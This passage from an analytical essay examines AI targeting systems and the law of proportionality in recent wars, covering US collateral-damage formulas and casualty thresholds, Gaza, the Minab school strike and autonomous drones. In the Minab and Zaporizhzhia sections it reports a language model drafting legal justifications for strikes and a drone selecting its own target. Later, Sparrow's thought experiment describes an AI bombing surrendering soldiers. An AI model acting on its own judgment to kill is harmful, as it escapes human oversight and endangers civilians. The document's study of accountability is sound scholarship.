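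The participants also had little at stake. West Point gave its cadets bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. A commenter on the blog Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israeli personnel had been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching. They may instead have been less careful, since an officer who expects to answer for real deaths may check more. Three of the five groups were cadets, who have never run a targeting cell. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their test with sergeants and mid-career officers.

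### Volume, habit and missing warnings

These results count against the simplest form of the common claim that people will approve whatever a machine proposes because a machine proposed it. They weaken Dorsey and Bo's argument much less, because it also concerns speed, system error and the software's role in choosing which targets a commander sees. Even an officer who assesses every recommendation sceptically does not see any targets the software left out.

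The number of recommendations also matters. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and a system that produces fifty a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90 per cent of the human-led targets but were wary enough of the machine to approve only half of its targets, they would still authorise 9,125 of the machine's strikes, compared with 90 from the human-led process. An officer who had to review fifty files in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each, including time to look for a less harmful option. The experiments asked people for only a small number of decisions, so they cannot show whether an officer would still be as sceptical by the fortieth file or in the fifth week.

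Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany conclude from this that the law should restrict strikes assisted by decision-support systems. Armies have never attacked every target the law allows, partly because they could not find them all, and these systems remove that restraint. One of their proposals is to presume that an assisted strike is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or to permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Somebody would have to define "high-value", and an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. But the proposal has the advantage that it does not depend on how alert the reviewing officer is.

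Habit may matter even more than volume. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The US cadets spent three months with their assistant, but the researchers then tested how it influenced them on a single dilemma, not whether they still caught its mistakes. A useful experiment would have officers work for months with a system that is nearly always right, then test whether they notice when it fails to identify a school.

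These studies also cover errors of oversight least. Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. This may be the most dangerous error in a proportionality assessment, since a forecast that leaves out families in a basement looks the same as a forecast for an empty building. Researchers could test for it by placing a photograph of a shelter several pages into the case file, omitting the shelter from the machine's forecast, and counting how many officers ask who is inside.

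## What recent wars show

Armed forces had procedures for parts of the proportionality judgement long before they had software that recommends targets. American planners forecast civilian harm with a standard formula, and for about fifteen years their commanders also worked under numerical limits on expected civilian deaths. How much of the judgement machines have taken over in Gaza, Iran or Ukraine depends partly on how much of it was already done by calculation.

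### Making a collateral damage estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) explains how American forces estimate civilian harm before a strike. The syllabus for a five-day course for new analysts (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) cites a newer version from July 2024, but the 2015 text shows how the method works.

Planners have to answer five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause? Would that harm be excessive, and does a higher commander need to decide?

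Analysts work through up to five levels:

1. Draw around the target the area that any conventional weapon in the American arsenal could affect, and look for civilian objects inside it.
2. Redraw the area for guided weapons.
3. Redraw it for the particular weapon the planners want to use.
4. Shrink it again, usually by setting the fuse so that the warhead explodes underground or inside the target.
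5. If civilian objects are still inside the area, estimate the casualties.

The analyst stops at the first level where the area contains no civilian objects. Some targets, such as a factory that serves both the army and civilians, always need a casualty estimate. Each level restricts the choice of weapon further, so sparing civilians may raise the risk that the mission fails or that friendly forces come under fire.

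The method already contains value judgements. At the first three levels, the area ends where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. The estimate excludes a family just outside it, even though the strike still endangers them. A commander who reads "low" on the form may not know that someone chose the 10 per cent threshold.

At the fifth level, the analyst multiplies each building's affected floor area, in thousands of square feet, by the number of people per thousand square feet and by a casualty factor. The factor is 1 for a building close to the explosion and 0.25 for one that only the outer half of the danger area reaches. The analyst takes day and night population densities from regional tables unless better local information is available.

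Suppose an apartment building has 9,000 square feet of floor space, half of it in the outer part of the area, where the casualty factor is 0.25. If the tables list four people per thousand square feet at night and two by day, the estimate is 4.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 4.5 casualties at night and 2.25 by day. The analyst rounds these up to 5 and 3, so with a casualty threshold of 4, only the night strike needs higher-level approval. If the building were close enough for a factor of 1, the estimate for the same amount of affected floor space would be 18 casualties at night.

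Software can easily produce a collateral damage estimate, and American analysts have used automated tools for this for years. The harder problem is that the estimate omits people whose presence planners cannot predict with reasonable certainty, such as drivers and pedestrians. It would include passengers on a train like the one at Grdelica only if someone had checked the timetable. It also leaves out secondary explosions and assumes that the weapon works properly. Tank guns and most aircraft guns need no estimate. When time is short, a forward observer or an aircrew may give a verbal estimate, which the Joint Chiefs describe as a degraded form of the procedure.

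In March 2017 an American bomb killed two Islamic State snipers in a building in west Mosul and set off explosives the group had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer found that the general would have refused if he had known. The standard estimate of civilian harm leaves out such explosions, and tables of normal occupancy are a poor guide to how many people will shelter in a building during a battle.

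Armies could find such weaknesses by comparing forecasts with results. Marc Garlasco, who selected targets for the Pentagon in 2003 and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that American forces never check anticipated deaths against actual ones, and that the 2003 estimates for Iraq relied on old census figures. The Pentagon replied that it routinely updates its method, but that measuring how well a particular tool reduces civilian casualties is generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed, saying that predicted and actual harm do differ. Without checking its forecasts, an army cannot know whether new software predicts civilian harm better than the old tables.

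### Casualty thresholds in Iraq and against Islamic State

For years, American commanders compared the estimated civilian casualties from a strike with a threshold, which Adams (2017) describes as a limit on the decision maker's authority. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the strike request went to a more senior commander and sometimes to the defence secretary or the president.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped command the air war against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the idea of setting limits on civilian deaths in advance came from a missed opportunity on 7 October 2001. An American drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians. Gersten, who was running the drone cell, was sure they were bodyguards. A few months later, US Central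 Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, held a conference to agree on the limits. If the limit was 6 and a strike would kill 4 civilians, the commander could proceed and the lawyers would have to stand down. This is one officer's recollection, but it suggests that the limits began partly as a way to end arguments about proportionality.

The limit on civilian deaths per strike was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Against Islamic State it was zero for most targets at first, and higher for senior leaders. In April 2016, Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* reported that commanders had gained more latitude. Defense officials later said the limit was up to 10 deaths where the strike was necessary, according to WCCB Charlotte's *New War Rules Emphasize Need To Avoid Civilian Casualties*. Defense Daily dates the looser rules to the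 end of 2016, so the change may have come in stages.

Exceeding the limit was not always difficult. Gersten described waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian deaths. Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". Gersten had to stop and make a telephone call, but if his account is right, the call did not lead to a second assessment of the strike.

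The Pentagon stopped using thresholds in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine because it found them neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, objected that civilians fare better when the threshold is low. That is plausible, but armies may also set low thresholds in campaigns where they have more time or fewer civilians are near the targets, and those conditions may explain some of the difference.

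### Do the numbers displace judgement?

Jessica Dorsey argued in January 2026 that thresholds and similar numbers displace the judgement that the proportionality rule requires. A threshold can act as an anchor, a starting figure that pulls later estimates towards it. If the limit is 20 expected civilian deaths, for example, a commander may regard 12 as low even when the target has little military value, and may stop looking for ways to reduce them. Dorsey traces this reliance on measurement to the Vietnam War, when American officials scored the security of villages with data that missed much of what was happening there. On this argument, decision-support systems continue the same practice at greater speed.

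Geoffrey Corn, whose explanation Dorsey cites, says thresholds only told commanders when to refer the decision to a superior and were never meant to settle how much harm is lawful.

The Joint Chiefs' text mostly supports Corn. It treats the threshold as a limit on authority and repeats that the harm must not be excessive. But an inconsistency in its wording supports Dorsey. The fifth question in the main list covers both whether the harm is excessive and whether a higher commander must decide. The appendix on casualty estimates includes only the second half of that question, although it adds shortly afterwards that the harm must not be excessive. An analyst who answered only the shortened question would compare the estimate with the threshold without assessing whether the harm was excessive.

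There is little evidence that thresholds change what commanders think. Statman and colleagues came close to testing for anchoring when they mentioned a figure of 30 deaths to some participants, but the results were inconclusive. Corn is probably right about what the thresholds were for. Dorsey's worry applies best to strikes below the limit, which no senior officer has to review. With a limit of 10, a plan expected to kill eight civilians in order to kill one sentry could be approved without anyone assessing the military value of killing the sentry.

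### Gaza

Two decision-support systems that Israel's army has used in Gaza have drawn particular attention. Gospel reportedly recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender reportedly identifies people as suspected militants. The best-known account of Lavender is an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

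According to those officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The army had found that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 to kill a battalion or brigade commander. Software also estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house of ten people counted as a house of five, even if all ten were still inside or relatives had joined them.

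The army rejects much of this. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. According to Outlook India's summary, the army says people carry out every step: an analyst finds the target, an officer with the necessary authority approves it, and a commander decides whether to attack. Defenders of the procedure also describe a target room where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets. This process is hard to reconcile with a 20-second check, unless some targets went through a shorter procedure or units under pressure cut the full one short.

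Later reporting also focused more on the orders than on the software. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel's high command had authorised mid-ranking officers, on the first day of the war in Gaza, to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, and had tightened the rules from November 2023. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had acted lawfully. This supports the earlier account of high limits on civilian deaths, but an army can issue such an order without targeting software.

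The reports agree that software helped find targets and that people set the limits on civilian deaths, but they disagree about how carefully officers checked each recommendation. If Abraham's account is accurate, a machine did much of the forecasting of civilian harm with a crude formula, and people judged the military advantage by a target's rank rather than by what that person was doing. People had also largely decided in advance how much harm was acceptable, and an officer then approved the strike.

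This closely resembles the price tags that Zając proposed for tanks and guns, except that the targets were people, often at home. A tank at the front has a fairly predictable use, but two militants of the same rank may differ greatly in importance, so a tag based on rank leaves out more of the military advantage than a tag for a tank does.

### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with help from the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform made by Palantir. The first day's pace was about one target every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand, so this pace does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each file.

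Maven combines more than 150 sources of data. It also used the language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Software that drafts a justification starts from the conclusion that the strike is lawful, which a legal adviser may reject. It is not publicly known whether lawyers could have the system argue against a target, or how often they rejected its drafts.

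On the first day, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Associated Press (2026) reported that doctors had counted at least 108 bodies by that evening and thought the true toll was higher. Iranian state media later reported 168 dead, and The New York Times (2026) cited an official Iranian figure of at least 175. In the most careful count, described in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, researchers identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168.

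The school building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show it inside the base in 2013 and behind a fence with its own entrance by 2016, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that American officers took the strike coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the site as military. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility or released its investigation.

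The fullest account of that investigation comes from unnamed officials in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described several missed chances to prevent the strike:

- An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
- The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets.
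- Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.
- No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, after cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one.

Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Military Times reported that former military officials also blamed people, because people had maintained the outdated data. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The change suggests that software could have helped catch the error, but it does not suggest that Maven failed at a task it already had.

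The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) differs on one important detail. It cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did warn users to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officers bypassed the warnings to save time. Staff relied on the software too much if they were waiting for a warning that never came, and too little if they dismissed one. Both errors could have occurred, since different people may have used different systems. They require different remedies, and only the full investigation could show which mattered more.

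The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the reporting does not establish that a machine decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final decision. Software seems to have played its largest role in assessing military advantage. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, including how each one served the operation's aims, and with Maven much of this work took minutes. Who or what forecast the civilian harm at Minab is not public. A person approved the strike, and so decided, at least formally, that the harm would not be excessive.

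But the central error came before any of these tasks, when officers mistook the school for part of a naval base. They therefore probably saw little or no civilian harm to weigh. Even a perfect judge of proportionality, human or machine, would have approved the strike from the same information. The Joint Chiefs had noted in 2015 that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Their procedure required analysts to distinguish protected buildings inside military sites and to warn the commander if their images were more than 90 days old. Any image from December would still have met that limit on 28 February. Minab is therefore strong evidence about target verification, but it shows little about whether people or machines are better at weighing lives against military advantage.

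### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Three people died, and early reports put the number of injured at nine. The New York Times investigated the wreckage with Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic experts. According to Outlook India's summary, they identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software, and software that appeared to have selected the target, probably the station's propane tanks. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* adds that the drone had no parts for remote piloting. Russia has not confirmed any of this.

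If the reconstruction is right, no person could have stopped the attack in its last moments. Accounts differ on how much people had chosen beforehand. According to Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the petrol station, and the software chose what to hit there. Help Net Security says operators sent it towards the area and the software chose the object.

Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends partly on how specific a target people chose. If they chose the station, the software may only have picked the point of impact, as a guided missile does when it steers towards the centre of a building, and the Geneva group's working definition would probably exclude the drone. If they chose only a district and told the software to look for fuel tanks, the drone selected its own target.

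There is no sign in either version that the drone performed the three tasks of a proportionality assessment. Recognising a propane tank does not require estimating how many customers are standing beside it, and nobody has reported that the drone could make that estimate or judge what destroying the tanks would gain. Any forecast of civilian harm, valuation of the military gain or decision about whether the harm was excessive must have come from the people who launched the drone, and it is not known whether they made one. If the station had no military use, weighing the harm could not have made the attack lawful.

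The drone was therefore much more independent than Maven in attacking but, on the available evidence, did less of the assessment. A weapon can remove a commander's judgement from the moment of attack without taking it over, because its users can send the weapon without making that judgement.

### More targets, more civilian deaths

The three cases involve suspected errors or breaches of the law. Shereshevsky and Shany worry that faster targeting removes a practical restraint, which would be a concern even if every recommendation were correct and every strike lawful. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on military targets but never requires them. An army that finds more lawful targets is therefore free to attack more of them.

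Total civilian harm can be large even when the expected harm from each strike is small. At a hypothetical average of 0.1 civilian deaths per strike, 13,000 strikes would be expected to kill 1,300 civilians. A commander could reasonably approve every strike, and nobody applying the rule to one strike at a time would see the total.

The military advantage of each further strike may also shrink as the target list gets longer. The first radar that an attacker destroys may open a route for its aircraft, while the fortieth may change nothing because the route is already open. A system that values radars by type would overstate the value of the fortieth, and a busy staff may not notice. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that these systems maximise the number of targets and do not address whether more strikes bring victory. He thinks leaders have confused the two. The war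 in Iran was still going on nine months after it began.

A longer target list could also help protect civilians, by letting a commander choose targets far from them and leave the rest alone. David Deptula, a retired American general, argued to Defense Daily that strict limits against Islamic State prolonged the war and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. On that view, faster targeting could save civilians by ending a war sooner. The limited record so far gives little support to the hope that AI reduces harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that it did. Shereshevsky also accepts that an army determined to destroy a great deal might do so without such software, and considers this an open question.

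Shereshevsky and Shany propose a fixed limit on expected civilian harm for software-assisted strikes. The limit would revive the American casualty threshold, which determined who had to approve a strike, but exceeding the new limit would count against the strike's legality.

Someone outside the army using the software would have to set such a limit, since the reported figures for Gaza show how high a force at war may set its own. Commanders could also anchor on the number, as Dorsey fears, and treat every strike below it as acceptable. A limit on each strike also does not cap the total number of civilians endangered. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Israel's high command set a total cap on 8 October 2023, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and lifted it two days later.

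## Who answers when a machine made the judgement

An investigator can question the people who set a cap on civilian deaths, such as the daily cap that Israel's high command set in October 2023. If a machine calculates for itself how many deaths a target justifies and gets the answer badly wrong, there may be nobody to question. Critics call this an accountability gap, meaning that unlawful harm occurs and a court or the public cannot properly hold anyone responsible.

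The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is the best-known version of the argument. It imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The AI identifies them correctly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow considers three possible defendants in the pilot's place and rejects them all. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns will do things they could neither predict nor control. The officer who sent the aircraft did not choose its victims. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative.

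Sparrow also holds that an army fights justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes, since that is the least it owes the dead. He therefore concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. He compares them with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame.

Sparrow does not apply this to every weapon that selects a target. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will miss its target, and Sparrow thinks the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough to artillery for the same rule to apply. Blaming the officer becomes less fair as the machine decides more. A version of the problem also arises when a person makes the final decision. If software labels an aircraft as hostile and a pilot shoots it down, someone must still be held responsible for the label.

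Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, concluded that commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers would usually escape both criminal punishment and civil suits, and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It also conceded that a state that used one could fairly easily be held responsible, so the disputed gap in accountability concerns individuals and companies.

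### From a breach of the rule to a war crime

An attack can break the proportionality rule without anyone committing a crime. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes excessive incidental harm a war crime, but in narrower terms than Additional Protocol I.

| | Proportionality rule | Rome Statute crime |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight of harm | Harm that "may be expected" | Knowledge that the attack "will cause" the harm |
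| Amount of harm | "Excessive" | "Clearly excessive" |
| Military advantage | "Concrete and direct" | "Concrete and direct overall" |
| Type of war | All, as customary law | Wars between states |

Article 30 defines knowledge of a consequence as awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the 2014 appeal of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, the ICC's judges took this to mean virtual certainty. A commander who thinks there is a fair chance of clearly excessive harm and attacks anyway may break the rule but does not commit this crime.

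The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which guides the judges, adds another requirement for prosecution. Where a crime depends on a word such as "severe" or "inhumane", a prosecutor does not normally have to show that the accused personally made that judgement. For excessive incidental harm, however, a footnote requires the perpetrator to have made the value judgement, and says that any evaluation of it must be based on the information the perpetrator had at the time.

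On a strict reading, the commander must have concluded that the harm would be clearly excessive and attacked anyway, which hardly anyone would admit. The footnote's second sentence supports a less demanding reading, in which the judges assess the commander's decision in light of what the commander knew. An officer who knew that a strike would kill sixty people to destroy one parked truck could not avoid liability by claiming to find this acceptable. The court has not yet convicted anyone of the crime, so the question remains open.

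### When the commander never weighed the harm

Software can leave a commander without the required knowledge in several ways. The simplest is a wrong forecast, as when the screen shows three expected deaths but sixty people are sheltering in the basement. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it means they lacked the required knowledge. The commander would have the same defence if a human analyst had supplied the figure, so the software creates no new gap in accountability here.

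The case is different if the forecast is right but the valuation is wrong. Suppose the screen shows sixty expected deaths, one parked truck and the word "proportionate", and the commander approves the strike without thinking. On the strict reading of the footnote, the commander made no value judgement and so is not guilty. On the other reading, seeing the figure of sixty deaths may be enough to convict. The commander could also argue that they honestly believed the harm was lawful because the program had called it proportionate. A mistake about the law does not usually excuse a crime, but Article 32 allows it to when it removes the mental element.

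Judges have good reason to reject this defence when the figures are extreme. If they accepted it, an army could protect its commanders from prosecution by having a program do the weighing. In a close case the defence would probably succeed, but so would a human commander's claim to have weighed the harm honestly, because the crime requires "clearly" excessive harm.

The commander knows least when an autonomous weapon alone finds the target, forecasts the civilian harm and judges whether it is excessive. The ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation helps a prosecutor show that the commander launched the attack. But at activation the commander may not know that the target exists, let alone who is in the building beside it.

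### When switching it on is the offence

A prosecutor might instead argue that activating such a weapon was itself criminal. Suppose tests show that a weapon makes one clearly excessive strike in every 200. A commander who uses it for five strikes runs a 2.5 per cent risk of at least one such strike. Over 1,000 strikes the risk is more than 99 per cent, which looks like virtual certainty.

The statute, however, requires knowledge that "such attack" will cause clearly excessive harm. If each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC maintains, a prosecutor could lose because the commander can be sure that about five strikes will be unlawful without knowing that any particular strike will be. If all 1,000 strikes are one attack, knowledge is easier to prove, but the prosecutor could still lose when the court compares the total harm with the overall advantage of all 1,000 strikes.

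It is easier to show that the commander broke the rule. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015) that autonomous weapons are weapons, not commanders, so the test is whether a reasonable commander would have deployed one. Commanders should not deploy one without training in what it can do and is likely to do. They should generally not send it on long unsupervised missions or into unfamiliar surroundings, where it might respond unpredictably. Crootof gives the Israeli Harpy as a lawful example, because a commander can limit in advance where and for how long it searches for enemy radars.

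A commander who ignored this advice could be reckless or merely negligent. Kate Devitt, a philosopher who works on military AI, describes recklessness as foreseeing harm and doing nothing to prevent it, and negligence as failing to consider probable harm. The Rome Statute's definition of this crime covers neither. The judges in the Galić case used a wider test, which required only that the attacker knew the circumstances that made excessive casualties foreseeable. National law can go further and punish negligent killing or dereliction of duty. States could close much of the gap by making it a crime to deploy a weapon recklessly, though they would have to prosecute their own officers for it.

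### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander answers for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them investigated. This looks promising, because "should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty. Human Rights Watch nevertheless found four obstacles:

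- A subordinate must have committed a crime, and a machine cannot have the intent or knowledge that a crime requires.
- The commander needs some warning, which a machine that chooses its own targets may not give.
- The commander must have been able to prevent or punish the crime. Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
- The commander must have had effective control, which a jammed radio link can remove.

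The first obstacle is decisive under present law, even if the commander understood the weapon well. The others depend on the circumstances, since an army could fit a reliable off switch and warn every unit after one failure. Human Rights Watch asks whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about others with the same programming. It should, because identical copies share the same faults, so one robot's unlawful act reveals much more about the others than one soldier's crime does about the rest of the platoon.

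Article 28 still applies to the people who work with the machine. If analysts knowingly enter false population figures so that strikes will pass the software's limit, they may be committing a crime, and a colonel who should have known and did nothing may be responsible too.

### Operators, lawyers and programmers

An operator who activates a weapon or approves a recommendation is criminally responsible only if they had the same knowledge required of a commander, but operators usually have less information. Operators acting under orders also have a defence under Article 33 of the Rome Statute if they were legally bound to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to turn on a weapon that the army has approved would seldom be manifestly unlawful.

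A legal adviser does not launch the attack, so a prosecutor would probably charge them with assisting it. Article 25(3)(c) applies only if the adviser helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An adviser who honestly misjudges the harm has no such purpose, but one who knowingly writes a false opinion so that the strike can go ahead might. If a language model wrote the opinion, the only possible defendant is the officer who passed it on, who may have sincerely believed it.

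The same requirement protects most programmers. The *Elements of Crimes* also requires that the conduct be associated with an armed conflict and that the accused knew the conflict existed. Someone who wrote a faulty casualty model four years before the war could hardly meet that condition. A programmer who removes apartment buildings from the model during the war, so that more strikes pass the assessment, is much easier to prosecute. But Human Rights Watch expects programmers and operators to blame each other, which would make it hard to prove whose instructions caused the attack.

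The officer who sets the permitted number of civilian deaths is easier to hold responsible than any of these. In both Arkin's table and Zając's price tags, somebody decides how much harm a type of target justifies. If a general permits a hundred civilian deaths for each sentry, that value judgement is recorded under the general's name. The general also knew that the weapon would apply it, and so may have ordered the crime that follows. Responsibility is much harder to assign if a network learned its values from thousands of examples and no one approved a figure. This is a practical reason to prefer preset limits, even though a trained system might judge individual strikes better.

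### Suing the manufacturer

The ICC can try only individuals, not companies. A company's executives could be tried, but a prosecutor would again have to prove that they meant to facilitate the crime. Victims would have to sue the company for damages, and Human Rights Watch examined how such lawsuits would fare in the United States, where courts are generally receptive to them.

American contractors are immune from liability when the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. This protection is weaker for standard products bought off the shelf, which could matter for general-purpose language models. But contractors are also immune from claims arising from combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the victims' families could not sue the United States or the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence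 system.

Even if the manufacturer had no immunity, the families would have to prove a defect. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer that they were defective. A civilian death is much weaker evidence of a defect in a weapon, because the law permits some incidental deaths and the weapon may have worked as its designers intended. The families would have to show that the software overvalued the target or underestimated the harm, probably with expert witnesses and without access to secret code.

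### What courts have done with human decisions

Human commanders are seldom convicted of disproportionate attacks either. Galić went to prison for a campaign of shelling and sniping at civilians. His judges considered one attack that might have had a military target, the shelling of a football match that soldiers were attending. They held that attacking a crowd of about 200 people, including many children, would clearly have been excessive, but his conviction did not rest on a separate crime of disproportionate attack.

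In 2011 another trial chamber of the same tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly over the shelling of the town of Knin in August 1995. The judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. They also held that it was disproportionate to fire at an apartment building where the Serb leader Milan Martić was thought to be. The appeals chamber acquitted Gotovina in 2012 by three votes to two. It found no basis for the 200-metre standard and said the trial judges had neither concretely assessed the military advantage of striking Martić nor made findings on the resulting casualties.

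Like engineers designing autonomous weapons, the trial judges in Gotovina wanted a number that would separate lawful shelling from unlawful, and could not justify the one they chose. They also found that the harm from shelling Martić's building was excessive without establishing either the civilian harm or the military advantage. A court reviewing a machine's decision would need findings on both.

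Broude and Levy based one of their test cases on the 2009 strike on stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz, which a German colonel ordered expecting no civilian deaths. Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reproduces the judgment's account of that night. The colonel had checked with an informant by phone at least seven times, through a captain, and the informant kept saying that only insurgents were there. The American pilots offered to fly low over the trucks to scatter the crowd, but the colonel refused, and the aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1.49 a.m. A United Nations investigation counted 74 dead civilians, an Afghan commission counted 30, and nobody established the true number.

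The German federal prosecutor closed the case in April 2010. German law required direct intent to cause disproportionate harm, and the colonel had expected none, so the question of disproportion "did not even arise". The prosecutor added that several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the advantage of destroying the fuel and killing Taliban fighters. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2011 that the strike could not be considered proportionate and should not have been ordered, although it found the colonel's decision understandable. The commission relied on information gathered after the strike, so its conclusion does not prove the prosecutor wrong. The colonel later became a brigadier general, according to ECCHR, a Berlin legal group that supports victims of the strike.

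Abdul Hanan, who lost sons aged 12 and 8, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. The court held in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (February 2021) that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths but that its investigation had been adequate. ECCHR wrote in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021) that it was disappointed by the outcome but considered the duty to investigate significant for other military operations abroad.

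The ICC finally used the charge of excessive incidental harm in 2024. That March it issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. In June it issued warrants for the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. All four warrants also allege attacks on civilian objects, while the excessive-harm charge covers any installations that counted as military targets. These cases may be easier to prove than Kunduz because the strikes continued for months, so the commanders could see what earlier strikes had done to civilians. But the ICC cannot hold a trial without the accused, and Russia does not recognise its authority.

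### How much of the gap is new

If the colonel at Kunduz had relied on software instead of the informant, and the software had reported no civilians, the prosecutor could have closed the case for the same reason. Criminal law punishes people for what they knew and chose, so it already excuses a commander who honestly acts on bad information. Much of what critics fear from machines is therefore already a feature of cases that don't involve them.

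A human commander who knows that sixty people will die and accepts this to destroy one truck has probably committed a crime. If a machine makes the same choice from the same facts, and no person saw those facts, nobody has committed a crime. Sparrow's example of a machine that bombs prisoners raises the same problem outside proportionality, since in neither case can the deaths be blamed on a factual error. Human Rights Watch adds that a soldier is responsible from the first offence, whereas a machine could repeat an unlawful act several times before any commander had enough warning to be liable.

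Courts have very rarely punished that choice in humans, but the loss still matters because convictions are a poor measure of what the law prevents. A legal adviser can warn a commander, "You could go to prison for this", and the commander may call off the strike. With an autonomous weapon, the adviser can give that warning only before activation, when no one yet knows about the sixty people and the truck.

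### The person who deploys it

The usual reply is that a human chose to use the weapon and remains responsible for it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, calls the user a better candidate for blame than the tool, but concedes that the gap argument is strongest when the machine acts unpredictably. Sparrow objects that officers would take the blame for actions they could not control.

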